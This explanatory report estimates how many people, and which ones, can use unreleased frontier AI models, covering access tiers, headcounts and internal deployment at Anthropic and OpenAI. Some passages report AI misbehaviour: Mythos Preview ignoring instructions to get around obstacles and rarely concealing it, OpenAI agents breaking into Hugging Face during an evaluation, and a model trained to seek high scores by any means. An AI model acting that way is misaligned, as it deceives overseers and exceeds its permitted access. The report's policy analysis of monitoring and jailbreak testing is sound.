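# How many people can use unreleased frontier AI models, and who they are

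## What counts as access to an unreleased frontier model?

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Before the developer releases a new model, its employees use the model for real work, contractors grade the model's answers, outside specialists try to make it misbehave, and some customers may get early access. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the policy researchers Delaney and Acharya (2025) estimated that this pre-release period lasted months for each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and thought that some important systems might never be released.

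An unreleased model is any model, or version of a model, that the general public cannot use at the time in question. No developer appears to publish a full count of the people who can use its unreleased models, and any count depends on what "access" means. A contractor who picks the better of two answers on a web page has some access, and so does an engineer who could copy the whole model to a disk. A count that combines the two is nearly meaningless, so this report describes the stages of a model's life and the kinds of access before giving any numbers.

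### One model, from first checkpoint to general release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI described the internal stages in its system card, the safety document that developers publish with a model. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. Access begins with the first checkpoint good enough to use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened the controls on who could reach them.

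At this stage, mainly the staff who train and evaluate the model have access. Data workers, who write, rate or converse to produce training data and are usually paid through outside vendors, may also have access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes hiring such workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Software now does some of this work. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

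The next form of access is internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems for real work. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model respects the limits set for it) before deploying it internally, and a bad result could block internal use. OpenAI then restricted the deployment for a period before making Astra more broadly available inside the company as a coding agent, a model that carries out multi-step programming tasks with little human input. In a product post, OpenAI dated the internal rollout to "weeks before launch". The system card's account of internal deployment doesn't include a head-count for either period.

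Outside testing mostly happens during internal use rather than after it. OpenAI ran internal and external jailbreak tests on Astra, in which people tried to talk the model past its refusals. It also worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, on attacks that place hostile instructions inside a web page or document. Some customers also seem to have had early access. OpenAI's product post quotes an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, on Astra's performance on Cognition's own benchmark and on plans to integrate it "on launch day". That suggests Cognition's engineers had run the model before launch, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

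On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Daybreak Access. This was a restricted release, meaning that the developer chooses which outside organisations can use the model. Paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on OpenAI's systems were to get access "in the coming days". However, Axios reported that Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would stay with a small group of testers, so one version of Astra could be public while another was still unreleased.

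Many models never reach general release. Anthropic stopped Mythos Preview at restricted release, giving it only to partners in its cyber-defence programme, Project Glasswing. A later model, Model 2, did not reach even restricted release. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quoted the company describing it as one of many "exploratory versions" it trains without intending to release them. Anthropic staff nonetheless used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and agentic work. For a model like that, internal deployment is the final stage, and nobody outside the company gets to check it.

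### What each tier of access allows

The stages describe when people get access to a model, and the table lists what they can do with that access, ordered by how much control the developer gives up.

| Access tier | What the person can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rate outputs | Compare or grade answers the model has already produced | Which answers the person sees |
| Converse | Send messages and read the replies | Logging, filtering, and the power to cut the person off |
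| Run as an agent | Hand the model a task along with tools, such as a command line | The tools, the walls around them, and any monitoring |
| Use with safeguards off | Get answers that the public version would refuse or a filter would block | Logging and the power to withdraw access |
| Retrain | Change the model's behaviour by further training, including its refusals | The training service and the computers that hold the new version |
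| Copy the weights | Run and alter the model on any sufficient hardware | Nothing, once the copy has left |

A person can have a later kind of access in this order without having used the earlier ones. An outside biosecurity expert may use a model with its safeguards off for three days and never run it as an agent. An engineer who maintains the storage systems may be able to reach the weights without ever having asked the model a question.

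Access within each tier can be wide or narrow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a narrow form of conversational access, a bug bounty that pays hackers to get past the company's filters. The hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement and may ask the model only eight set biological questions. Agent access at Anthropic is much looser. Most staff who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it change code and run simple commands without approving each one, and Anthropic concedes that human review of the remaining commands appears weak even when commands are disguised in simple ways.

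People can retrain a model without having a copy of it. Anthropic sells a service that lets customers fine-tune some of its models, but it filters their training data for harmful material and keeps the resulting model on its own or its partners' computers. Staff can usually do much more than customers. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal users at frontier companies may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems, and let it launch training runs.

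The last row of the table, access to model weights, differs most from the others. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who only uses a model sends requests to computers that the developer runs, so the developer can record the requests, block some of them, and end the access at any time. In July 2025, as Delaney and Acharya recount, a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the developer xAI. That is a serious lapse, but a developer can stop such a leak by switching off the access. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy of the weights. The thief can run it without the developer and without any filter that ran as a separate program, and further training can wear away the model's built-in refusals.

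METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, observes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that taking a model off a public service ends the risk from outside users, and that stopping internal use ends the risk from internal users. The risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Anthropic guards against theft by requiring a second employee to approve any request to reach the weights, and by using network limits to slow the transfer of files that run to several terabytes.

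### Why staff often get fewer safeguards

Company staff have often used the strongest models with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Kwon and Casper explain that the company controls the environment and the users are "employees rather than anonymous actors", so it accepts some extra risk in return for better performance. Refusals of borderline requests slow researchers down, and engineers have little use for a model that can't access the codebase.

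A developer can remove either of two kinds of safeguards. The first is training the model to refuse certain requests. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. The second kind is a safety classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. A model can still refuse requests when its classifier is off, so "no safeguards" can mean that the classifier is off, that the model is helpful-only, or both.

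Developers also use helpful-only versions to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on the graders' scheme, while those who also had Claude with its safeguards removed scored 63%. In a related test, staff of the consultancy Deloitte worked with both the standard and the helpful-only versions over three days, so people outside the company do sometimes use helpful-only models, though only briefly and under contract.

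Other outsiders can also use models with safeguards off. Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers after a manual review, and one life sciences company may use up to 10,000 such exemptions on released models. If The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is right, an oversight left a much larger gap for data workers, and the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

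AI companies have started to reverse their practice of relaxing safeguards for internal use, at least on their strongest models. OpenAI now says its own safety rules require safeguards on Astra even for internal deployment, and it monitors all use of Astra with tools. It tightened its controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", which suggests that employees could already do so.

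### The trusted-insider argument

The lighter treatment of staff rests on an argument that people seldom state in full. Most of the danger in releasing a model comes from scale and anonymity, because a few of its millions of users will want to do harm and the developer cannot tell which. Internal users are few by comparison, and the developer knows who they are, has interviewed them, can watch what they do on company machines, and can dismiss or sue them. By this reasoning, internal use carries little risk, and safeguards that slow staff down do more harm than good.

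That argument is reasonable, and its critics partly accept it. METR agrees that a system built around testing before public release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious end-users or mass adoption. But it is hard to find a developer making the argument explicitly. No developer is known to have called its internal users "a small trusted group", which is a paraphrase. Kwon and Casper come closest to stating the reasoning in their line about employees and anonymous actors, but they are describing the companies' logic in a paper that criticises the lack of oversight. The closest wording is "a small group of trusted testers", which Axios used to describe OpenAI's plan for Astra's cyber features, not staff in general.

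Of the premises, "known" best fits what developers disclose. Anthropic, for instance, lets only devices that it manages and has approved connect to systems that hold model weights.

The word "vetted" is less well supported. The strict published checks apply mainly to particular outsiders, such as the government users of Anthropic's Claude Gov, who must hold at least a US Secret clearance. As late as August 2025, Delaney and Acharya were still proposing security clearances for key staff at the companies as something that "might also be appropriate". Anthropic's February 2026 security goal for its stronger models does not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. That definition includes the people at the top tier of access, regardless of their skill or intent.

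Much of the monitoring of internal use is aimed at the model rather than the employee using it. OpenAI watches Astra's internal use for misalignment, meaning behaviour by the model that nobody intended. Anthropic's main check on internal coding, as of February 2026, was a second AI model that looked for misaligned actions in a sample of what the coding agent did. Neither is designed to catch an employee who asks for something harmful and gets it. Anthropic also had systems that screened for misuse such as bioweapons work, which it ran "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic.

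*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney and Maheshwari, 2026) helps show what the argument leaves out. It asks developers to report on two threats, insiders and AI systems that misbehave on their own, and to assess means, motive and opportunity for each. For insiders, trust in staff bears on motive, the access tier sets the means, and monitoring limits opportunity. These factors are of little help in assessing misbehaving AI systems, because an agent can go wrong even when the engineer using it is honest.

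### Rules for counting

A count of people with access can be ten times too high or too low, depending on a few choices that often go unstated in published figures.

A simultaneous count is the number of people with access on a given day, and a cumulative count is the number who had it at any time in a period. Anthropic reports that its bug bounty has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. Assuming 100 a month, the cumulative total for the nine months to February 2026 would be about 100 if the same people came back every month and about 900 if every month brought new people. The simultaneous count suits questions about who could misuse a model today. The cumulative count is better for questions about leaks and secrets, because people who leave still know what they saw.

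The number of people permitted to use an unreleased model can differ from the number who have used it. The 10,000 exemptions at the life sciences company are a ceiling, and far fewer people may have used one. Until November 2025, Anthropic gave exemptions to large customers as whole organisations. It then began giving them to individual employees who could show a need, so the same customer's permitted count could be very different before and after the change. The number of people eligible for access is an even looser measure. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold the clearances that Claude Gov requires, but a clearance alone does not give anyone a login.

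People at customer organisations chosen for a restricted release have access to an unreleased model, so they belong in the count, but under a separate label. Adding them to the staff figure would make the internal group appear to jump in size on the day a restricted release began. *Deployment Guidance*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes standards for the industry, makes a similar distinction. It groups a developer's personnel with a limited number of outside testers, and puts models "released in a restricted manner" for research in a different category.

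This report counts people, not accounts or agents. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, but that figure measures how much work staff hand to agents. One engineer can start hundreds of tasks and still counts once.

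## How many people work at the frontier developers, and who are they?

A developer's headcount is much easier to find out than the number of people with access to its newest models. It is an upper limit on how many employees can use an unreleased model on a given day, though the true number may be much lower.

Anthropic had 85 employees in January 2023, and OpenAI had 375 that February. By 2026 each employed several thousand people, most of whom had joined recently.

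### Where the figures come from

The firmest figure is for Anthropic, which had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Both numbers come from its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company needs before it can sell shares to the public, which Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. The filing is preliminary, but a count of employees on a past date is unlikely to change much between drafts. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) both report the two numbers, and the blogger behind thezvi traced the second to page 228 of the filing.

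IBTimes UK also reports that the headcount grew by about 170%, or a factor of 2.7, over the year to 30 September 2026. Anthropic would therefore have had about 1,960 employees a year earlier.

These numbers cover only employees. The 5,300 probably excludes consultants, because the filing's rules on selling shares list them separately from employees. It also excludes raters and tutors paid by outside vendors.

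OpenAI has no public document like this. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public that year (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Its company-wide figures therefore come from the press, which reported in March 2026 that it had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The 2023 figures for both companies come from *Pro Weekly: The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (The Information, 2023), whose reporter learned Anthropic's numbers while preparing a chart of its management.

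Two other sources fill gaps in Anthropic's series, though neither is as good as the filing. *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives quarterly estimates from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) gives a round figure of 3,000 for December 2025 without citing a source.

| Developer | Date | Employees | Kind of source |
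|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report, The Information |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | Press report, The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Registration statement |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2025 | about 1,960 | Calculated from the growth rate in IBTimes UK |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 3,000 | Press figure of unstated origin, Shibu |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 4,747 | Vendor's estimate, Revelio Labs |
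| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Registration statement |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report, The Information |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report, The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press reports |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | 8,000 | Plan, from press reports |

The vendor Revelio Labs estimated that Anthropic had 1,341 employees in the last quarter of 2024, 43% more than Anthropic's own figure. The gap is proportionally much larger for earlier years. Revelio Labs' growth figures imply 447 employees at the end of 2022, while The Information's figure for the start of 2023 is 85. Vendors often build such estimates from online professional profiles, and people who advise a company, contract for it or have already left it may still list it as their employer. That could explain the gap, and why the relative error shrinks as the real workforce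 grows.

The figure of 3,000 for December 2025 also looks too high. Anthropic had about 1,960 employees at the end of September 2025, so it would have had to grow by half in two months and then slow sharply to reach 5,300 ten months later. The figure may include contractors or have been rounded up. The calculations below use only the filing and the press reports of 2023 and March 2026.

### How fast the workforces have grown

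Doubling times make growth comparable across periods of different lengths. If a headcount grows from N₁ to N₂ in t months, the doubling time is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂/N₁). Anthropic grew from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, a factor of 5.6, so its doubling time was 21 × 0.693 ÷ 1.730, or about 8.4 months. The table below applies this formula to each pair of consecutive figures and treats "late 2023" as the end of November.

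| Developer | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 to late 2023 | 3.5 | about 6 months |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 3.1 | about 8 months |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 5.6 | about 8.4 months |
| OpenAI | February 2023 to late 2023 | 2.1 | about 9 months |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 to March 2026 | 5.8 | about 11 months |
| OpenAI | March 2026 to end of 2026, as planned | 1.8 | about 11 months |

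The first Anthropic row is the least certain, because if the date of the later count is off by a month, the result changes by about half a month.

Anthropic's headcount has grown steadily in the 21 months since the end of 2024, doubling about every 8.5 months before September 2025 and every 8.4 months after. Revelio Labs' data instead show annual growth rising from 60% in the third quarter of 2023 to 146% in the second quarter of 2026. Press reports and the filing show that headcount more than tripled in 2023 and grew a little more slowly after that. Revelio overcounted most when Anthropic was smallest, so its series starts too high and understates early growth.

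OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees would continue the pace of the previous two years. In absolute terms, it means adding 3,500 employees in nine months, a net gain of nearly 400 a month. Anthropic's net gain over the year to September 2026 was about 280 a month.

If OpenAI grew as planned, it would have had about 6,600 employees on 30 September 2026, the date of Anthropic's count. The two companies together probably had around 12,000 employees in the autumn of 2026, up from fewer than 500 in early 2023.

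### Most employees arrived within the past year

Many employees at a company that grows this fast are new. If a company grew from 100 employees to 300 in a year and nobody left, 200 of the 300, or two thirds, joined during that year. If some of the original 100 left, the share of newcomers is higher. In general, when a workforce grows by a factor of g in a year, at least 1 − 1/g of its employees have been there for less than a year.

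NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes Anthropic as having "tripled in size in a year", which would mean at least 67% of its employees had joined within that year. The 170% growth reported from the filing is slightly lower. It implies that at least 63% of the 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, or at least 3,340 people, had been there for less than a year.

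About 940 people worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024, so they make up at most 18% of the later workforce. The 300 people who worked there in late 2023 make up at most 6%.

Departures lower these shares of long-serving staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports retention results from May 2025 by the venture firm SignalFire. Of the people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

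A two-year retention rate of 80% corresponds to keeping about 89% of staff each year. If the workforce grows by a factor of g in a year and a fraction r of last year's staff stay, newcomers make up 1 − r/g of the workforce. For Anthropic, this raises the share of newcomers from a minimum of 63% to 67%. OpenAI grew more slowly but lost a larger share of its staff. Doubling every 11 months means growing about 2.1-fold in a year, so at least 53% of OpenAI's staff would have under a year's service, and about 62% if people left at the rate SignalFire found.

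The evidence for these corrections is thin, especially for Anthropic. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so SignalFire's 80% figure covers perhaps a hundred people who joined a tiny start-up. Employees who joined a company of thousands may behave differently, although the large rise in the value of their shares gives them a reason to stay.

Another SignalFire statistic is hard to reconcile with the 80% retention rate. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them in August 2025, compared with 2.18 times at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. If Anthropic's ratio had applied to the whole company over the following year, a net gain of 3,340 people would have required about 5,300 hires and 2,000 departures. That is more departures than the company had employees when the year began.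 An 80% retention rate would mean fewer than 400. The lower number seems more believable, and the ratio probably describes an earlier period or a narrower group of engineers. Either way, more people worked at Anthropic at some point in that year than the 5,300 who were there at the end.

The tenure result depends heavily on growth. Google hires 1.17 engineers for each one it loses, so its engineering workforce is barely growing. That puts 1 − 1/g close to zero, which leaves out most newcomers because they replace people who have left. If DeepMind keeps 78% of its staff over two years and isn't growing, about one person in eight would be in their first year, compared with nearly two in three at Anthropic.

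New employees are not necessarily inexperienced, and some will have used unreleased models at a previous employer. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. These ratios don't show what fraction of Anthropic's hires came from rivals. Most newcomers lack a long record with their current employer, though, and a long record is part of what people usually mean by a trusted colleague.

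### Technical staff and everyone else

Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) ten days before it filed its registration statement. The study uses internal employment records, data on employees' use of AI, surveys, and interviews with 17 employees. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, and the other two work at MIT and the software company Atlassian. Anthropic sells the product whose effects the study describes, so it has an interest in how people read the findings. That interest matters less for the staffing shares, which can be counted from payroll records, than for the explanations of why they changed.

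The technical share of Anthropic's workforce fell from 61% to 56% over the preceding year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Applying 56% to the 5,300 employees gives roughly 3,000 technical staff, though the study and the filing may use different dates and count employees differently.

The number of technical staff grew about two and a half times even though their share of employees fell. A year earlier, 61% of about 1,960 employees would have been about 1,200 people. The number of other employees rose from roughly 760 to roughly 2,330, or about three times. Financial Express and NDTV both note that technical hiring kept rising in absolute terms. Sales, finance and recruitment expanded faster. Administrative teams grew little, which Wilmers and colleagues connect to AI assistants that now handle scheduling, email and routine requests.

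Neither 3,000 nor 5,300 is the number of people with access to unreleased models. A technical employee might work on billing software and not need the newest checkpoint, while a sales employee might demonstrate it to customers. Technical and other employees are also becoming harder to tell apart. Financial Express describes a sales representative at Anthropic who used AI to build a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours, work that an engineer would once have done.

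There is no comparable breakdown of OpenAI's staff, but its job advertisements suggest where it is growing. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open positions at the leading developers in early March 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic, having grown over a year from 18% to 28% of vacancies at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up only 7% of vacancies at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic.

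Within the sales category, both companies were adding technical jobs that help customers put AI to use. These rose from 11% to 17% of vacancies at OpenAI and from 5% to 11% at Anthropic. People in these jobs work with customers but need engineering skills, so they are hard to classify as technical or non-technical.

Vacancies measure the staff a company wants, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on custom chips were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research. Yet the company planned to add 3,500 people by the end of the year, so either each advertisement stood for about five hires on average, or OpenAI expected to post many more. The shares of openings in each kind of work are still useful for showing how a workforce is changing, and at both companies they suggest that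 researchers are becoming a smaller minority.

### Fewer juniors as a share, but more of them

The share of junior employees in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14% in the 2026 study. Among new technical hires, it fell further, from 27% to 9%. The overall share changes more slowly because juniors who joined earlier remain in it until they leave or get promoted.

Anthropic had about 420 junior technical employees in the autumn of 2026, or 14% of its 3,000 technical staff. At the end of 2024 it had about 940 employees. If roughly 61% of them were technical, as in 2026, and 21% of those were junior, it had about 120 junior technical employees in early 2025. Their number therefore grew several times over, even though they became a smaller share of the company.

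Wilmers and colleagues attribute much of the change to Claude. Engineering and research teams were relying on it to write code and find bugs, and by April 2026 they had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams reported that AI had led them to reduce their hiring, as did one in five in software engineering. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. But most of the managers surveyed didn't report cutting back because of AI, and a company with plenty of money and a strong reputation can hire more experienced people whether or not AI reduces its need for juniors. The timing is some evidence that AI was a cause, since job advertisements for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, but the staffing records alone can't separate the two explanations.

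Most people in Anthropic's technical departments are therefore new to the company, but most are not at the start of their careers. Employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change department in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. This makes it harder to infer what someone has worked on from their current job title, and would make a list of who needs access to a particular model go out of date faster.

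### Where the employees are

Revelio Labs estimates that about 74% of Anthropic's staff work in North America, with Northern Europe next. Applying that share to the filing's headcount gives about 3,900 people in North America and 1,400 elsewhere, though these figures share the weaknesses of Revelio's data. Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on CNN, reports that the workforce is mainly in San Francisco.

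The group outside the US has been growing by design. In September 2025 Anthropic said it planned to triple its international workforce that year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). The plan included the company's first Asian office, in Tokyo, and more than 100 new positions across Dublin, London and Zurich. Anthropic wanted the new staff mainly to serve customers, since nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the US.

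The clearest national headcount for OpenAI is for the UK, where companies must file accounts. Its British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people a month in 2025, Ingham reports. By April 2026 roughly 200 people worked at OpenAI in London, and that month the company signed a lease on an office with room for 544. Based on the March estimate of 4,500 employees, the London staff were between 4% and 5% of the company. The subsidiary does research and development as well as sales, and charges the cost of the research and development to its parent.

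The gap between 110 and 200 shows a weakness of company accounts. They give the average headcount over the year, which in a fast-growing company is well below the number at the year's end. They also reach the public late. OpenAI's 2025 figures only became news in October 2026.

Sales vacancies suggest where the next foreign employees will be. In March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had just over half of their sales openings in the US. Anthropic had 29% in Europe and 19% in Asia-Pacific, while OpenAI had 21% in Europe and 24% in Asia-Pacific. Denain and Hutcheson found none in China, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa.

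### Developers inside larger companies

Headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI cover the whole company, including lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI belong to much larger businesses, so their headcounts depend on which employees are included.

Total headcount is least informative for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX had about 22,000 employees at the time of its share sale in June 2026, according to Tiền Phong. Most of its business is rockets and satellites, so the total is useless as an estimate of how many people work on xAI's Grok models. It is also a poor upper limit, because it would make xAI look several times the size of OpenAI.

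Google DeepMind's own staff would be too small a group to compare with Anthropic's 5,300, because Google's existing sales organisation sells the Gemini models that DeepMind builds. Denain and Hutcheson found that DeepMind's job vacancies are a poor guide to sales for the same reason. It would be fairer to compare DeepMind with Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical employees, or to count the Google staff who sell and run Gemini along with DeepMind's. DeepMind files company accounts in the UK, where it has its headquarters, but a headcount from them would have the same limits as OpenAI's British figures and would leave out people whom Google employs directly in other countries.

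It is also unclear who belongs to Meta's AI division and to the AI teams at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The parent company's total headcount would be far too high, but counting only the research group would miss engineers elsewhere in the company who put the models into its products and might use them early.

Even with a perfect boundary, the counts would not be equivalent, because developers differ in which jobs they give to employees. In March 2026 xAI was advertising 27 positions for producing and grading training data, which Denain and Hutcheson read as a preference for doing that work in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no such vacancies, and developers other than xAI tend to outsource the work or advertise it less openly. Someone who rates a model's answers at xAI may therefore be included in its headcount, while someone who does the same job for Anthropic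 usually works for a vendor and isn't among the 5,300.

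## Which employees can use a model before it is released?

Developers describe employees' use of their newest models with words such as "widespread" and "heavily" rather than with numbers. Anthropic has disclosed the most about which of its staff get a model and when. OpenAI has described times when it narrowed access, and much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

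According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 to its employees first and released it afterwards, as it had with its other frontier models. At that time, employees used Opus 4.6 more than any other model, for research, model training, security and work on the safeguards for released models.

The company was more careful with the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Early training results suggested that it would be unusually capable, and for the first time Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before giving staff an early version for "widespread internal use". The review was meant only to gain some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems while working on them. Anthropic judged the result satisfactory, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. By 7 April, 42 days later, some outside partners also had access.

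The word "widespread" is the only clue to the size of the group. Anthropic's headcount was doubling about every 8.4 months, which implies roughly 2,900 employees on 24 February, about 1,700 of them in technical jobs. Anthropic listed research and development, model training, security and deployment safeguards as uses for Mythos Preview, and technical staff do most of that work. So between 1,000 and 2,900 employees could probably use the model in those first weeks. The lower figure is a guess at what "widespread" means, and the upper one assumes that headcount grew steadily and that contractors had no access.

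Employees also used rougher versions of the model than the one described in the system card. Anthropic saves snapshots throughout training, and some of the worst behaviour it reported came from early snapshots that staff were already using.

Wide internal use serves safety as well as commercial purposes, because staff find problems that formal tests miss. Anthropic learned from tests, staff reports and automated monitoring that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions to get around a technical obstacle. Much more rarely, the model was dishonest about doing so or tried to make it harder to notice. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, this concealment occurred in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. At that rate, a tester would need about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

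*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, suggests that the main review should still come before wide internal use, since internal use may pose the greatest danger. This is a fair objection to allowing wide internal use first, and accepting it doesn't require giving up the evidence from staff. Finding rare failures takes a large volume of varied work. A few dozen people running many agents in a closed-off environment could supply the volume, but probably not the variety that comes from engineers, security staff and researchers doing their normal jobs.

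### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, disclosed two further models under the names Model 1 and Model 2. The table shows how widely these and three better-known models were available.

| Model | Use by Anthropic's staff | Use outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wide use, before release | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide use from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review | Restricted release to partners |
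| Claude Mythos 5 | Heavy use | Restricted release to partners |
| Model 1 | No wide use expected | No wide release expected |
| Model 2 | Limited use in better-controlled settings, then heavy use | No plans for release |

Model 1 is roughly as capable as the two Mythos models, but Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely, even among its own staff. Anthropic employees therefore don't automatically have access to every internal model.

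Anthropic first deployed Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls, and allowed heavier use later. The review before the first deployment consisted mostly of discussions among senior people with a stake in the decision, and took much less time than a review before public release. It also relied mainly on evidence from older checkpoints, because there had been little time to test the newest version. Anthropic acknowledged both limits. Starting in the better-controlled settings partly compensates for them, since a mistake there should do less damage.

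Researchers and engineers probably have the most to gain from Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Its lead was much larger on a test in which models have to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

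If its growth was steady, Anthropic had roughly 4,300 employees on 15 July, about 2,400 of them technical. Model 2 could have had any number of users up to 4,300. Axios reported that staff also used Mythos 5 "heavily", but that describes the amount of use rather than the number of users. A few hundred engineers each running many agents could use a model heavily, and so could several thousand employees with a chat window.

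Mythos 5 also complicates the count. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security professionals, the public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but has classifiers that block a broader range of requests. An employee using Mythos 5 has access to an unreleased version, although millions of people may be using the same weights through stricter filters.

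Some internal models probably have very few users. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek a high score by any available means, to study how the habit would spread to other tasks. Hardly anyone outside that research project would have a reason to run it. Adding up the users of each unreleased model would count some people more than once. If 2,000 employees can use Model 2 and 50 of them can also use an experimental version, 2,000 employees have access in total, not 2,050.

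### OpenAI has taken access away as well as granted it

OpenAI has both reduced and expanded internal access to its models. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, a July 2026 post about models that can work on one task for a long time, OpenAI said it paused internal use of a model and then restored access for a limited group of users. OpenAI also restricted internal access to GPT-6 Astra at first, then made the model broadly available to staff.

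These statements show the order of events, but the rest is inference. If OpenAI hired according to its plan, it had about 5,800 employees in July 2026, so a "limited" group could be a few dozen people or well over a thousand. "Broadly available" suggests that most engineers could use Astra before launch, but it doesn't show whether lawyers and recruiters could.

If OpenAI pauses all access to a model, the simultaneous count drops to zero that day. The cumulative count doesn't change, because the people who used the model still remember what it could do and may have kept its output. Restoring access to some of the same people doesn't raise the cumulative count, but giving access to someone who joined the company during the pause adds one to both counts.

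Slowing a model's public release helps prevent misuse by outsiders, but it can also lengthen the time in which only employees can use the most capable version. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The longer period of employee-only access is a good reason to restrict internal use too, as OpenAI did during Astra's early deployment.

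### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

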